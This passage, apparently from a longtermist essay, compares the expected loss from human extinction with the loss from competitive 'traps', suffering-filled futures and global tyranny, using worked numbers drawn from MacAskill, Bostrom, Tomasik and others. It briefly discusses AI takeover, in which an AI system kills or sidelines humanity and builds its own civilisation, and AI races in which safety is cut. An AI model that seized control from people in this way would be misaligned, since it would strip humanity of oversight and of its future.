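| Value of the trapped future | Expected loss from the trap | Compared with 0.10 for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0189 | About a fifth as large |
| 0.5 | 0.0945 | Slightly smaller |
| 0.1 | 0.1701 | 1.7 times as large |
| −0.5 (worse than nothing) | 0.2835 | 2.8 times as large |

Given these probabilities, the trap matters more than extinction if it destroys more than about 53% of the future's value. Hanson expects people in a competitive future to be "basically happy", so he would presumably choose a figure near the top of the table. Someone who expects an economy of anxious, copied workers might choose the bottom row.

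Assadi doesn't say how bad he expects an evolutionary future to be. But he points out that the best possible future could be many times better than a good one, since the number of future people and the quality of their lives could vary widely. If what spreads best is only loosely related to what is good, competition could produce a pleasant world that is still far worse than the best possible one.

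The table slightly overstates the loss from extinction. Some of the futures lost to extinction would have ended in the trap anyway, so the average value of those futures is 1 − 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.895 rather than 1. So even in the evenly balanced case, eliminating the trap alone would gain slightly more (0.0945) than eliminating extinction risk alone (0.0895).

### The case for better futures

The same effect is much larger if we are more pessimistic about the futures in which we survive. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving those futures is roughly as important as ensuring that we survive.

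MacAskill distinguishes "surviving" from "flourishing". Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or from permanently losing control to AI. Flourishing is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids such a loss, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He and Moorhouse define the best feasible future as one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.

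Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, but raising the quality of the future if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would be as valuable as removing every threat to survival.

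He and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition could succeed because the island is large and close, the crew navigate well, or a few small boats get there even if the ship doesn't. They argue that the island is small, because a civilisation can do well in most respects and still lose most of the available value through one serious moral mistake. They also think future people are unlikely to steer towards it by default.

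The argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous civilisation would achieve most of what matters might put it at 80%. If survival and flourishing are both 80%, the two problems are equally large, at 16% each.

The 72% also covers every way the future could fall short, and competition is only one of them. A world government that ended competition but imposed mistaken values would still leave most of the loss. People could also freely choose a mediocre future and never regret it.

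MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with the point that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably worse than average in other ways, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated. If someone stops rival powers minutes before they destroy themselves with a new weapon, the powers will probably still be rivals the next day. Saving that world is worth doing, but people who assume it would then go as well as a world that was never in danger will overestimate the gain.

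### If another civilisation took our place

Human extinction might also be less likely to leave our part of the universe empty than it seems. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Combining these estimates, the chance that it stays empty is at most about one in four.

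If those other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears. In the earlier example, the expected loss from extinction would fall from 0.10 to 0.025, about a quarter of the loss from the trap. The loss from the trap would stay at 0.0945 because a civilisation stuck in permanent competition would go on occupying the space. It might even spread faster than a happier one and leave no room for anyone else.

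Brauner and Grosse-Holz would object to treating the replacements as equals. The values we would hold after careful thought probably depend partly on human biology and culture, so they expect a human civilisation to come closer to realising those values than an alien one would. This reduces the discount but doesn't eliminate it. Other species would also have to escape their own races to the bottom, and we have no evidence about how often any species does.

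AI takeover is a different case because an AI system that killed or sidelined humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future has to believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill uses this point against people who say that nobody can tell which surviving civilisations would be better. If they were right, it would be just as hard to say why AI takeover is bad for the very long run.

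### Can anyone change the odds?

The most common objection to working on better futures is that the effects won't last. Extinction is permanent, but a reform or treaty may make no difference after a few thousand years, much as most decisions made in ancient Sumer no longer matter.

MacAskill replies that a history full of upheaval doesn't have to continue that way, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but always settles in one slot. If institutions run by AI can preserve their goals, or the first owners of distant star systems can keep them, choices made shortly beforehand could last as long as extinction. He estimates that what happens this century will settle about a third of the current uncertainty about the future's value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement, and it assumes that AGI will probably arrive within decades.

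Even if lasting change is possible, extinction is easier to work on than a permanent trap. People can agree on what extinction is and often on what might cause it, and they can tell whether a vaccine or an asteroid survey works. There is no such agreement about traps. Hanson considers much the same future as Bostrom and sees nothing that needs preventing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that it is generally easier to stop a specific event this century than to steer civilisation reliably for millions of years, though they aren't sure how much easier. MacAskill regards tractability, meaning how much difference an effort would make, as the strongest argument against his own position, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

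Another approach is to prevent extinction first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has some value, but not much. The descendants who would use it well are the ones least likely to do harm anyway. They would also need enough coordination to stop any one group from setting out alone, and people in a competitive trap lack that coordination.

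Assadi measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. He suspects the difference is small. Someone who believes more strongly that competition shapes history and that leaders' choices count for little should worry more about value erosion, but also has more reason to doubt that good decisions can prevent it.

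Suppose diplomats could raise the chance of strong coordination without a world government from 40% to 50%. Under the lower-bound formula, the minimum probability of an evolutionary future would fall from 0.21 to 0.175. After allowing for the chance of extinction, and assuming that the trap destroys half the future's value, the gain is about 0.016. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to about 8.4% would gain the same amount if each future lost to extinction is worth 1. Some projects, such as better defences against engineered viruses, might reduce extinction risk by that much. Nobody can point with similar confidence to a project that would make lasting coordination among great powers ten percentage points more likely.

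Assadi's doubt is strongest if competition has always governed history and always will. It is weaker if, as Bostrom suggested in 2002, there is a short period in which people can still prevent a race from starting. A modest effort during that period might do a lot of good, and almost none afterwards, but it is hard to know when the period is.

### If preventing suffering comes first

All these comparisons treat extinction as a loss, but some people think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness. For them, some futures, perhaps many, are worse than an empty universe.

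Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates about a 70% chance that if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. The estimate leaves out happiness. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die painful deaths soon after birth. They might also run detailed simulations of suffering creatures, or use vast numbers of simple programs that learn through something like pain. All of this could happen in a future that people chose, but Tomasik still worries about competition because it could replace compassionate settlers with others who don't care what their programs feel.

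In a worked example from the same essay, settlement by compassionate humans would cause half a unit of suffering, and settlement by anyone else, including aliens, would cause one unit. If humans are certain to stay compassionate, it is better for them to settle space if the chance that aliens would otherwise do so is above 50%. But if there is an even chance that evolution or a badly designed AI will replace humane values before settlement, the expected suffering from human settlement rises to 0.75 units. Human settlement would then be better only if the chance of alien settlement were above 75%, and Tomasik doubts that anyone can be that confident.

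In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) is somewhat more optimistic about a future without uncontrolled competition, because there would be less pressure to make minds learn as fast as possible. But it would still be far from ideal, since people who had ended competition might simulate the evolution of life for science or amusement. He also disputes Christiano's hope that patience will favour altruists. Companies and armies can plan far ahead too, and a selfish person who expects to live for a billion years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. Cooperation among the powerful should survive because it benefits them, but kindness towards beings with nothing to offer in return might not.

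A strong focus on suffering can also reverse the ranking of traps. Most people find Bostrom's society of unconscious machines horrifying because it contains nobody whose welfare matters. But that also means nobody in it suffers, so someone who cares only about suffering might prefer it to a happy civilisation in which a small minority lived in agony.

Most people give weight to both good things, such as happiness, and bad things, such as suffering. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. He still tends to favour making good futures better, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberately created misery, but he is far from certain.

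Even people with a strongly suffering-focused view have reasons not to welcome catastrophe. A disaster is more likely to set civilisation back than to end it, and the survivors might be crueller. Tomasik opposes trying to block space settlement. He thinks the attempt would probably fail, because whoever carried on regardless would end up with most of the power. He prefers a bargain in which people who worry about suffering let others pursue their plans for space in return for stronger safeguards. He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the most successful strategies are never the first to defect.

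### When preventing one danger increases another

The risks can't be ranked independently, because even a temporary race can do permanent harm. Bostrom's 2002 example was a race to build weapons from microscopic self-copying robots. Each side would have a reason to build more of them and to strike first in a crisis, and a war could kill everyone. A race to build AI could end the same way if developers cut corners on safety. Some of the 10% chance of extinction in the earlier example would therefore come from competition, and an agreement that stopped dangerous races would reduce both figures.

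Stopping a race can also be dangerous. In the same paper, Bostrom argued that a powerful country or coalition might have to use force, as a last resort, against a state that refused to control a technology capable of destroying the world. Force might work against a small state, but using it against a nuclear power could start the war it was meant to prevent.

If the remedy is a world government, the main danger is the lasting tyranny that Caplan fears. Assadi warns that any move towards such a government raises that risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that giving a global government the power to stop dangerous technology would probably raise existential risk overall.

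We can use the illustrative numbers to estimate how much risk of tyranny might be acceptable. Without a world government, they imply a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of an evolutionary future if civilisation survives. If that future loses half its value, the expected loss is 15% of the value of a good future. A world government that was sure to prevent the trap would therefore still be worse than none if it had more than a 15% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth nothing. If the tyranny would be as bad as a good future is good, the limit falls to 7.5%. If the government also halved the chance of extinction, from 10% to 5%, the limit for a tyranny worth nothing would rise to about 19%. Caplan's 5% estimate doesn't tell us whether a world government would stay within these limits, because it is the chance that a lasting totalitarian world state appears at all, not the chance that a world government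 turns into one.

Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a single government. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count work on peace and international cooperation among the best ways to improve the future, because it reduces the chance of both extinction and the worst futures in which people survive. Narrower projects may attract less attention and so offer more opportunities, but they probably do less for cooperation in general. A well-monitored agreement to slow AI development, for instance, could make an accident less likely now, and its members could later use the same inspectors to enforce limits on copying digital minds or launching spacecraft.
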